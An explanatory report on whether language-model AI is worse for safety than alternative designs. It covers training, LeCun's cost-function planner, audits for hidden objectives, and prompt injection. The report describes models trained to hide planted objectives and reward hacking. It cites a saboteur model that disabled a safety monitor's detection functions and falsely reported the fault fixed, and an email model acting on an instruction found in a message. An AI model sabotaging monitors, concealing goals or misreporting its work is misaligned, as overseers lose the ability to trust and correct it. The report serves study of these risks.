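# Ways the language-model paradigm is worse for safety than its alternatives

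## Text-trained general models and the systems they are compared with

The language-model paradigm is the practice of building general AI by training a neural network to predict human text, then training it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini were all built this way. The classic writing on AI risk, from the 2000s and early 2010s, described a powerful optimiser whose goal could be almost anything, with no reason to expect it to share human values. Language models, by contrast, hold conversations, give recognisable answers to moral questions, and take on tasks described in a sentence. Many researchers concluded that language models would be easier to make safe than the systems they had expected.

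Other researchers draw the opposite lesson. A network trained on a large part of what people have written absorbs dangerous technical knowledge. It can persuade, it may copy human vices, and it can produce fluent explanations that do not match the computation behind them. It also lacks a firm boundary between the instructions it should follow and the text it should only read, and it has no written objective for an inspector to check. Companies can quickly turn it into an agent and ship it to millions of people. Whether these problems make language models worse for safety than an alternative depends on the alternative and on how developers build the models now, which has changed since the optimistic arguments first appeared.

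### From text predictor to agent

Developers first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In pretraining, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network has to predict each token from the ones before it. If the network gave the actual next token a probability p, its penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, to reduce this penalty. Over trillions of tokens, reducing it further requires learning grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal about how people behave.

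This stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts the text used to train Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, at more than 10 trillion tokens. Besides human prose, that total includes code, synthetic text, and prompts and preference data from later training.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error on a reward signal. In RL from human feedback, the reward is based on which outputs people prefer. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, such as whether a maths answer is right or code passes its tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more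 likely. The reasoning models of the last two years learn their ways of reasoning through this kind of training. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes models that learn through RL to produce a long chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in the source text, which pushes it to resemble its sources, most of them human. By contrast, RL with a checker makes any string of tokens that earns the reward more likely, whether or not it looks like something a human would write.

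A model alone only produces output. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools and memory. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a description of the current state. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a file edit. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, in a loop that can continue for hours.

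The leading models of 2026 are hybrids of text training and heavy RL. OpenAI credits pretraining, RL and alignment work together in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and its safety overview attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of outputs during RL. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also describes pretraining followed by post-training, which is directed towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

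Little is publicly known about how the top laboratories train their models, so the usable figures for RL's share of computing come from elsewhere. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that RL took 17% of the computing in one full pipeline, about 1.4 million GPU-hours, excluding offline data generation. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, gives far higher figures. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that post-training used more computing than pretraining the base model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor claims that 85% of the computing went into additional training and RL on top of Kimi K2.5, an open base model from Moonshot. These are a vendor's statements about a specialised product, and the 85% includes training other than RL.

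*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the ideal RL share of a fixed compute budget rises from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to about 28% for one of 680 million. Those models are tiny, so extending the trend to frontier models is a guess. It is consistent, though, with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. RL's share of compute is also only a rough guide to its influence, because a fairly small amount of RL might change how a model acts more than that share suggests.

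### The alternatives

"Language models are worse" could mean worse than any of five quite different things.

An RL agent trained from scratch starts with random weights and no human text. It learns from reward alone, usually in a simulator. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Such agents can find strategies that no person would have tried, but nobody has yet built one that can do nearly as wide a range of tasks as a language model.

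A narrow tool does one kind of task, such as designing proteins or playing Go, but the category's boundary is unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts biomolecular structures, as general-purpose because people can adapt it to a variety of biological problems, even though it cannot draft a contract or run a phishing campaign.

The aim of using a collection of narrow services is to get the usefulness of a general system without building one. Each service does a bounded job, and people or simple software combine the results. Eric Drexler has worked out this arrangement in the most detail. The collection is general, but no single service has a goal that spans the whole.

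A planner with an explicit cost function, as in the design Yann LeCun favours, uses one component to predict the outcome of each possible action and a separate one to score those outcomes. It then picks the action with the lowest cost. In principle, an engineer can inspect the scoring component to find the system's objective.

A non-agentic predictor, such as Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, only answers questions or estimates probabilities. It would have no goals in the world and no tools for pursuing any, so a person would have to act on its answers.

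AlphaZero and AlphaFold exist and work within their limits, but general-purpose versions of the cost-function planner, the service collection and the non-agentic predictor are mostly designs. Critics of language models are therefore often comparing the known faults of a deployed product with the intended properties of a design. The product will have more known faults because hundreds of millions of people use it every day.

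### The case for language agents

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a serious argument for optimism, and any hazard has to be weighed against it. They use the term "language agent" for a scaffolded model that keeps its observations, beliefs, goals and plans as sentences in a file. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where each character has a text backstory and a running "memory stream". The scaffold has the language model score memories for importance, draw general conclusions from them, and write a plan for the day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day canvassing his neighbours.

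Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that language agents reduce or remove three problems found in other deep learning systems. One is misspecified reward, where the reward does not capture what the designer wants. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. An agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the race. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that with a language agent nobody has to find the right reward formula, because the user can write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and rely on the model's common sense to interpret the instruction.

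Goals can also generalise wrongly when the reward is right. An agent that learned to gather apples and pick up shields among monsters kept picking up shields after the monsters had gone. Another, trained to fetch cheese in a maze, went to the corner where the cheese had been during training. In both cases, training rewarded two things at once and the agent learned to pursue the wrong one. With a language agent, the user can state the distinction directly, for example that keys matter only for opening chests, or that colour matters and shape does not.

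The remaining problem is uninterpretability. A network trained end to end produces no explanation that a person could follow, and its choices can be baffling, like the 37th move in AlphaGo's match against a Go champion, which live commentators took for a mistake. A language agent's goals and plans are written in English in a file. The model that writes them is still opaque, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare it to a human brain, since we can understand why people act as they do without examining their neurons.

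Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also give numerical estimates, based on Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 breakdown of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives, Carlsmith gave a probability of 0.4 that safe systems would be much harder to build than comparable power-seeking ones, 0.65 that some systems would then meet inputs that trigger power-seeking, 0.4 that this would grow until humanity was permanently disempowered, and 0.95 that the disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide both 0.4s by ten and halve the 0.65, which gives about 0.05%. When they instead halve the 0.4s and reduce the 0.65 by a quarter, they get about 1.9%. They offer both results as illustrations. The results differ nearly fortyfold, mostly because "very substantially" can be read as cuts of very different sizes,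 and partly because "moderately" can too.

*The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*, a LessWrong post, adds that language models learn to speak and absorb human values long before they are capable enough to take over anything, so developers can question them while training is still shaping their drives. It also argues that training can convey good behaviour through examples, where older approaches would have needed a formal definition. One commenter agreed with most of this but objected that deep neural networks are far more opaque than the hand-written symbolic AI of earlier decades. The objection is fair when language models are compared with symbolic AI, but it doesn't favour AlphaZero over them, because AlphaZero is also a deep neural network.

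The 2023 argument correctly predicted that language agents would be widely deployed. Its account of how they work has held up less well. The claim that language agents bypass misspecified reward is true of the scaffold, where the goal is a sentence. But the model that interprets the sentence has now gone through a great deal of RL, with reward functions that people had to write, and a flaw in those rewards can change how the model reads the sentence. As examples, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own paper cites language models that learned from human feedback to tell users what they wanted to hear, and InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, explaining how to steal without getting caught.

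They also anticipated some of the pressure to use RL, writing that developers would have a reason to invest in it if language agents did badly at tasks that need practice. They suggested confining RL to modules for narrow tasks, but developers instead used it to train the language model itself.

Another of their assurances has weakened for the same reason. They argued that a very capable model would not secretly steer its agent towards its own ends, because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, so it would have no incentive to mislead and no idea how to. But *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* notes that current training includes long sequences of tool calls and observations, which give a model plenty of opportunity to learn what its outputs are for. They also argued that any long-term plot would have to sit in a memory file that people can read. That argument still has force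 as long as people do read the file and its sentences mean what they appear to mean.

AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that imitating people pulled early language models towards human-like goals. The RL phase of a reasoning model resembles AlphaZero's training, and may pull the model back towards the alien optimisers of the classic arguments about AI risk. The essay gives no measurements to support this. It also argues that human-likeness should be little comfort, because humans are a catastrophic risk to one another.

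### Worse in what way, and worse than what

This report considers harm from both misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm done by people who direct an AI system towards harmful ends. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of ends that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes roughly this distinction, between malicious use and malfunctions, and counts loss of control as a malfunction. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 also has separate threat models. One concerns a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns a system that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that can act on its own and conceal that it is doing so. The categories can overlap, since the second of these threat models allows that somebody may have deliberately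 directed the system towards the harmful goal.

The distinction between misalignment and misuse matters because a design can do well on one and badly on the other. An agent that reliably does what its user asks poses less risk of misalignment, but it will also reliably help a user who wants a weapon. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini limited their estimates to misalignment from the start, so neither the 0.05% nor the 1.9% includes misuse. Kirk-Giannini repeated this limit when replying to a critic, Yum, who argues that alignment may be a net loss for safety once misuse is counted.

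"Worse for safety" is a comparison, so it needs a stated baseline. A workable definition is that language models are worse than an alternative on some hazard if they bring more expected harm from that hazard while doing the same useful work. Much of the disagreement comes from people using different baselines. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare language agents mainly with RL agents that might become equally general. They grant that building no agents at all may be safer still, though they worry that goals could emerge unexpectedly in a pure question-answerer as it improved. Someone else could find a language model far more dangerous than a protein-design tool without contradicting them.

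Three questions help to keep the comparison honest for any given hazard.

- Has anybody measured it? A randomised trial with human participants, a test on a model in a laboratory, an incident in the field and a thought experiment all turn up in these debates, and they do not deserve equal weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds robust evidence for some harms, including those from AI-generated media, and for others only modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory.
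- Does it come from text or from generality? The test is to imagine a system that can do as many things but never trained on human writing. If it could plan any laboratory experiment, it would need to know about pathogens however it had learned, so that danger would belong to generality. A habit of flattery picked up from human conversation would be a better candidate for text. With hybrid models there is a further suspect, because an agent that games its tests may have got the habit from RL, as the CoastRunners boat did without reading a word.
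- Would the alternative avoid it at equal capability? A Go program will never talk anybody out of their savings, but it cannot answer their email either. If an alternative is safe only because it does less, the fair comparison has to include what people will do about the missing capability, and they may well go and get it from a language model. If the alternative is a bundle of narrow services that together match a general agent, the hazard may come back once somebody connects them.

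## Conceptual analysis and blind audits of systems without a written objective

Critics often point out that nobody can read a language model's goals by inspecting it. This is also true of most trained systems, including some of the proposed alternatives, so the criticism needs narrowing before it counts against text training in particular.

### What the training formula describes

Pretraining does have an explicit formula. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, and a network with weights θ, the next-token loss is

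L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token in the text. It is the −log p penalty described earlier, averaged.

The loss compares a prediction with a token that somebody has already written. When a person asks the finished model a question, no such token exists, so no part of the system calculates the loss or tries to lower it. The loss explains how the weights got their values, but two networks with the same loss could still respond quite differently to an unfamiliar input. The loss also doesn't depend on what the text is for, so a correct prediction of a liar's next sentence scores as well as a correct prediction of an honest person's. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, points out that the original GPT-3, a base model, often responded to a factual question by repeating it or writing variations on it, which is plausible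 text but useless as an answer.

Post-training adds more objectives without making the resulting system easier to read. In RL from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict raters' verdicts. The definition of a good answer is therefore encoded in that network's weights, not written down where an inspector could read it. When a program checks the answers, the target is readable code, but it covers only tasks that can be checked this way.

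An old-fashioned chess program, by contrast, searches ahead and picks the move that scores best under an evaluation function that a programmer wrote. It uses that function at every move, so editing the function changes how it plays. A programmer also writes the reward function for an RL agent trained from scratch, but only the training process uses it. Training produces a network whose goal, if it has one, is somewhere in the weights. The maze agent went to the usual corner instead of the cheese even though its reward function was clear. A language model is one step further from a written objective, because several signals shaped it, some of them unreadable, and the only goal it receives in words is the one in its prompt.

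Hubinger and colleagues introduced the standard terms for this gap in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). The base objective is what training selects for. The trained network may itself search for good actions by its own criterion, which they call a mesa-objective. Training only tests behaviour on training inputs, so a mesa-objective that produces good behaviour there can survive even if it leads to different behaviour after training. They worried most about a network that behaves well in training because it expects this to protect a different objective.

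Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) argues that reward in RL strengthens whatever computations led to it and that, contrary to a common assumption, the agent will not necessarily come to want reward. If Turner is right, an inspector can still learn from the reward code which habits training strengthened, but cannot read the agent's goal from it.

Both works are conceptual arguments, not measurements, and they apply to an agent trained from scratch as much as to a language model. On this hazard, a language model is therefore only slightly worse than an RL agent trained without human text. It is worse by a larger margin than a planner that consults a written objective whenever it acts.

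### LeCun's objective-driven design

Yann LeCun has made the best-known case for building such a planner. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". His architecture has six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, the world model predicts outcomes, the cost module scores them, an actor searches for the best series of actions, short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that every module is differentiable. The system can therefore calculate how a small change to an action would change the cost, and improve the plan step by step.

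The cost has two parts. A task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail costs penalise dangerous states anywhere along the way. In symbols, the planner chooses actions a₁, …, a_N to minimise

C_task(s_N) + Σₜ G(sₜ)

where sₜ is the predicted state after step t. LeCun's example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. The top level of the planner minimises the distance to Paris, which gives the level below it the subtask of minimising the distance to the airport, and so on down to getting a taxi. Guardrail costs apply at every level, and LeCun wants them to be immutable.

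This approach is appealing because it gives a dangerous plan a bad score before the system acts on it, whereas fine-tuning only makes a dangerous output less likely. No wording in a user's request can change G.

LeCun paired this design with an argument that language models are beyond repair. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

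P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, the probability of a correct answer is about 0.37 for 100 tokens and about 0.00004 for 1,000. The value of e would have to be about 0.0001 for a 1,000-token answer to be right nine times out of ten. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

The algebra is right, but the assumptions are poor. The formula assumes that nothing later in the answer can repair a wrong token, but a model can notice a mistake and correct it. Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability e at each token, and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability c. In the long run, the model is on track for a share c/(e + c) of the time, which is about 91% for e = 0.01 and c = 0.1. That value of c is invented, but any c above zero keeps this share from falling towards zero as the answer gets longer.

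The formula also treats errors as independent. If a model can fail only by misreading the question at the start, and does so with probability 0.01, it gets 99% of its 1,000-token answers right. Real errors probably fall between these extremes, with most tokens posing almost no risk and a few hard choices causing most of the failures.

The lecture listed planning, mathematics and tool use among the things language models do badly. Since then, developers have used RL to train these models on long chains of thought and sequences of tool calls, and agents now work for hours at a time. They could not do this if the formula held with e anywhere near 0.01.

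LeCun's planner would also compound its errors, because it applies one world model repeatedly and each prediction starts from the last. The usual remedy is to act, observe the result and plan again. A language agent gets much the same benefit when its scaffold returns the error message from a failed command. Even if the formula held, it would show that language models are incompetent at producing long outputs, which is a different fault from pursuing a bad goal.

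Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun set up a company to build world models soon after leaving Meta. The company, AMI Labs, promises on its website that its systems will be "controllable and safe" and will plan "subject to safety guardrails", for uses such as industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. Its front page presents this as an aim and does not specify any guardrail or how one would be tested.

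LeCun is relaxed about current systems. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he discussed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. If he is right, his diagnosis gives little support to his own design, because an agent that causes harm by doing exactly what people asked has a badly specified objective. Writing that objective as a cost function would not have corrected it or fixed the sandbox.

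### Whether a readable cost function would help

Anybody could have read the reward function for the CoastRunners boat, and it was still wrong. A guardrail can also be readable and wrong. In the sum above, G is a penalty that the planner trades against progress on the task, so somebody has to choose its size. If the penalty is too small, the planner will accept some danger for a big enough gain. If it is too large, the planner may do nothing, because almost any action carries some predicted risk. An engineer could replace the penalty with a hard limit, but would have to define that limit for every situation the system might meet.

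A cost function can include a readable line of code that penalises injury to people, but some other part of the system has to work out whether a predicted state contains an injured person. In LeCun's design, a learned world model supplies the predicted states, and part of the cost module, the critic, is also trainable. Much of the opacity has moved from the objective into the terms it uses. AlphaZero has the same problem on a small scale. The rules of chess define a win exactly, but the search rarely reaches the end of the game, so it relies on a network's estimate of who is ahead.

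According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved that their world-model architecture recovers the true variables behind raw observations, such as an object's position and velocity, up to a linear rotation. The proof requires those variables to follow a Gaussian distribution and the training data to cover the possible states roughly evenly. Under the same conditions, planning in the learned representation gives the same actions as planning with the true variables.

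The group also tested a simulated robot arm with two joints. With evenly sampled positions, the learned representation accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles. With data from an RL policy pursuing a goal, the figure never exceeded 50%. A guardrail on the joint angles would then base its penalties on bad estimates of them. This weakens the safety case, because a deployed machine mostly collects data while pursuing goals. Still, somebody could prove and test this result, and there is no comparable theorem about when a language model's representation of "harm" is accurate.

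A written objective therefore has real but limited value. It applies to every user, it doesn't change with the wording of a request, and when it is wrong, someone can find the faulty line and fix it. The people who saw the boat circling could work out why by looking at the points system, whereas diagnosing a similar failure in a language model takes a research project.

### Auditing for hidden objectives

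Researchers have tested whether that diagnosis is possible by planting an objective in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The result is encouraging for developers checking their own models, but less so for outsiders, who seldom get to see a commercial system's weights or training data.

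Human teams are scarce and cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, had automated agents audit the same model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger test of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, scepticism about AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, by training it either on conversations that displayed the behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also trained every model not to confess, using a milder or a stricter method. The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

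With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a helper model write varied opening fragments, which the target continued as raw text, outside the chat format in which it had learned to keep quiet. Tools that read the network's internal activity helped in some cases. On one target, a sparse autoencoder, which splits that activity into features a person can label, raised detection of the bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Another tool, which pushed the network towards patterns associated with honest answers, cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the targets confessed to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

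How a model had been trained mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confessing, but in 22.2% on models that had learned it from conversations and received the stricter training. On the latter models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

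These numbers could overstate or understate how well audits work. The investigator had ten guesses and knew that there was something to find, which made the task easier. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than a goal that emerged diffusely over a whole training run. But they used a small model as the investigator, and a stronger one might use the tools better.

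Some audits may also have failed because training had not reliably instilled the behaviour they were looking for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen3-14B did. Because the control was Qwen3-14B, this result applies mainly to the benchmark's smaller Qwen versions, not to the Llama models behind the figures above.

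Looking inside the network can give very clear results when the investigator knows where to look. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that removes the part of a model's activity it shares with a panel of reference models and examines what is left. In its test, two models each had three planted objectives, including promoting an imaginary dessert called Lunaria Mousse, and the method found features that referred to the mousse by name. But the researchers ran it on transcripts in which the objective was already visible and compared them with harmless ones, and an auditor with no initial suspicion would not have such transcripts.

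None of these tests included benign models, so they could not measure false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested two benign models and three trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, all derived from Claude Sonnet 4.5. One saboteur, asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists and reported the problem solved. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human researcher had two hours to judge the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the benign pair.

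Without him, the automated agent flagged only one of the three. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always recorded the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. The saboteurs were also easy to catch, since nobody had trained them to hide. When given the words "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors, but the auditor did not find this during the game.

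Another weakness of automated audits is that the score depends heavily on how the auditor is set up. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario, a second acts in it and a third scores the result from 1 to 10. They used it to measure reward hacking, here meaning the use of unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration cut the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of models. Giving it records of the target's performance on a related benchmark raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1 for another. Most of that increase appeared even when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract. A low score from such a tool is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, because a different set-up might have produced a high one.

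The audits show an advantage of text training that its critics tend to overlook. The most successful tools in AuditBench all work by getting the target to write something. An auditor can question a language model, write part of its response for it, or have it continue an isolated sentence, none of which is possible with a Go network. This advantage shrinks as models get better at withholding information, and it depends on their words having some connection to what the network is doing. But if an RL agent trained from scratch had an equally hidden goal, the auditor could examine only its actions and weights.

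### Measuring preferences as utilities

If nobody wrote down an objective, perhaps researchers can reconstruct one from a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted a utility function to the answers. Their statistical model gives each outcome i an average utility uᵢ and a variance σᵢ², so that the probability of choosing i over j is

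P(i over j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide gap in utility makes the choice nearly certain, and a narrow one makes it close to a coin toss. They reported that the choices were largely consistent and became more so in more capable models, and that some of the values were ones developers had not intended. If this amounted to a real objective, it would partly answer the complaint that language models have none to inspect, and it would also be alarming.

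Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, replicated the basic measurement on seven models, correctly predicting 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting. They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, with a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who could not see the promise compared work done for a favoured outcome with work done for a disfavoured one. Work done for the favoured outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

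The null result is convincing because the same set-up detected other influences. Urging the models to make an effort produced the better piece in 76.8% of comparisons, and tying success to a harmful cause made the work worse. So a model can rank outcomes very consistently without working towards the ones it ranks highly. But the experiment tested only writing quality, and a preference might still affect what an agent decides to do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gives some reason to think so. The preferences it inferred from models' choices between actions with uncertain outcomes described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

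Other critics dispute the consistency itself. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes may break down on new ones. It tested 100 "ladders" of related statements, comparing each rung with 30 fixed alternatives, and the results cast doubt on whether the models have coherent values.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) examined a related use, in which software asks a language model how much a particular person would pay for various items. If the model estimates £10 for one item and £6 for another, it should also estimate that £4 would compensate the person for getting the second instead of the first. The answers were inconsistent enough that no single utility function could represent them. The study tested a model's estimates of someone else's preferences, so it does not refute Mazeika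 and colleagues, but the inconsistency is a problem for anyone hoping to get a planner's written objective by asking a language model for the numbers.

### Whether a constitution is a written objective

Anthropic directs Claude's post-training towards the values in a published constitution, which might serve as the missing written objective. Anyone can read it, criticise it and compare it with what the model does. In that respect it is more informative than the next-token loss, which is the same for every model trained by text prediction.

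But a constitution is not an objective in the sense that LeCun's cost function is, because no part of the system uses it to score actions and reject those that score badly. Developers use the document to produce training material and grade answers, and the resulting weights may or may not match it closely. A constitution is more like an RL agent's reward function, but it is written in prose, which a model or a person has to interpret before assigning rewards.

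In AuditBench, training a model on invented documents describing a new behaviour was enough to give it that behaviour, and auditors found behaviours planted this way more easily than those learned from examples. By the same reasoning, values taught through a constitution might be easier to check than values learned from demonstrations, though none of these studies tested that. One of the two benign models in the sabotage audit was trained on documents derived from a version of Claude's constitution, and it still behaved worse than the production version of Sonnet 4.5. But it was built on an internal variant that also misbehaved more than the production version, so the comparison can't show what the constitution contributed.

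Prose also leaves the model to settle conflicts between values case by case. Millière argues that many successful attacks on language models exploit this by setting the norm of being helpful against that of avoiding harm, and that current training instils shallow habits where people would stop and deliberate. A cost function avoids the ambiguity by giving each consideration a weight, so the planner can always resolve the conflict. But someone has to choose the weights before knowing which situations will arise, and the planner will apply them reliably even if they are wrong.

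## Proofs and attack tests on mixing instructions with data

A language agent's goal is a written sentence, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini counted as an advantage. But the agent also reads emails, web pages and files, where a stranger can write sentences too. Prompt injection happens when a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. The jailbreaker is typically the user, whereas the user is more likely to be the victim of indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives inside something they asked the model to read.

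### How trusted and untrusted text get mixed

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The scaffold joins the developer's rules, the user's request and the emails into one sequence of tokens. The network uses a single table to convert each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so the word "send" gets the same embedding in the developer's rules as in a stranger's email.

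Attention then mixes the positions together. At each layer, the network updates its representation of a position c with a weighted sum over the positions it can see. If T is the set of trusted positions and U the set of untrusted ones, the sum is

Σ_(j in T) α_cj · W · h_j + Σ_(j in U) α_cj · W · h_j

where h_j is the representation of position j in the layer below, W is a learned matrix, and the attention weights α_cj add up to one. The network adds the two parts, and nothing in the total records how much came from each. Setting every untrusted weight to zero would remove the danger, but the assistant could then no longer summarise the emails.

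Developers mark who wrote each part of the input, usually with special tokens that open and close each role's text. The embeddings for these markers come from the same table as those for ordinary tokens. Software can strip imitation markers from incoming text, but the network still has only a learned tendency to respect the real ones.

A model can act on requests in its data even without an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small model acting as an email client, told to summarise messages and never to act on requests inside them. One message contained a request to confirm receipt, and the model called the function for sending email.

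### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Attackers exploited the confusion of data with instructions before language models existed. In a buffer overflow, a program writes an attacker's data past the end of the memory set aside for it, and the processor may run some of that data as code. Processors can now block the execution of memory marked as data, which stopped many of these attacks but not all. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the database executes part of the input. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The database parses a command containing blanks before it receives the visitor's input, so the input can only fill a blank.

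*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why separating commands from data works for SQL but fails for language models. SQL has a grammar, so a parser can tell a command from a value. English grammar doesn't mark which sentences are instructions to the machine and which are content, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

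Even if English had such a grammar, a second obstacle would remain, because much of an agent's usefulness depends on letting data change what it does. When a user asks an assistant to read an email and book whatever meeting it proposes, the email is supposed to determine what the assistant does. Parameterised queries avoid this problem because their values never have to change the command.

### The inseparability proof

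Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that training can never fully prevent prompt injection in such models. Their formal system takes a trusted prefix s and untrusted text u, embeds both with the same function, and turns the result into probabilities over actions. Some actions carry authority, such as refusing a request, approving a tool call or writing to memory.

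The property they want is "semantic-faithful control", which means that these decisions may depend on what the untrusted text means but not on how somebody has encoded it. If u and u′ have the same meaning, then

control(s, u) = control(s, u′)

The proof begins with an ideal detector that sees only the network's representation of an item and has to guess whether the item came from a trusted source. If half the items are trusted and half are not, its lowest possible error rate is

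P = (1 − TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of representations. It is 1 when the distributions do not overlap and 0 when they are identical, in which case the detector does no better than chance. If TV is 0.98, the error rate is 1%, so the detector would misjudge about 100 of 10,000 items drawn equally from the two distributions.

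Pant and colleagues then use the attention sum to show that untrusted text reaches the positions where the network computes its decisions. They also argue that good behaviour on the training examples cannot guarantee good behaviour on other inputs, because people can express any meaning in a practically unlimited number of ways and training covers only a finite number of them. They conclude that no mechanism entirely inside the shared network can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

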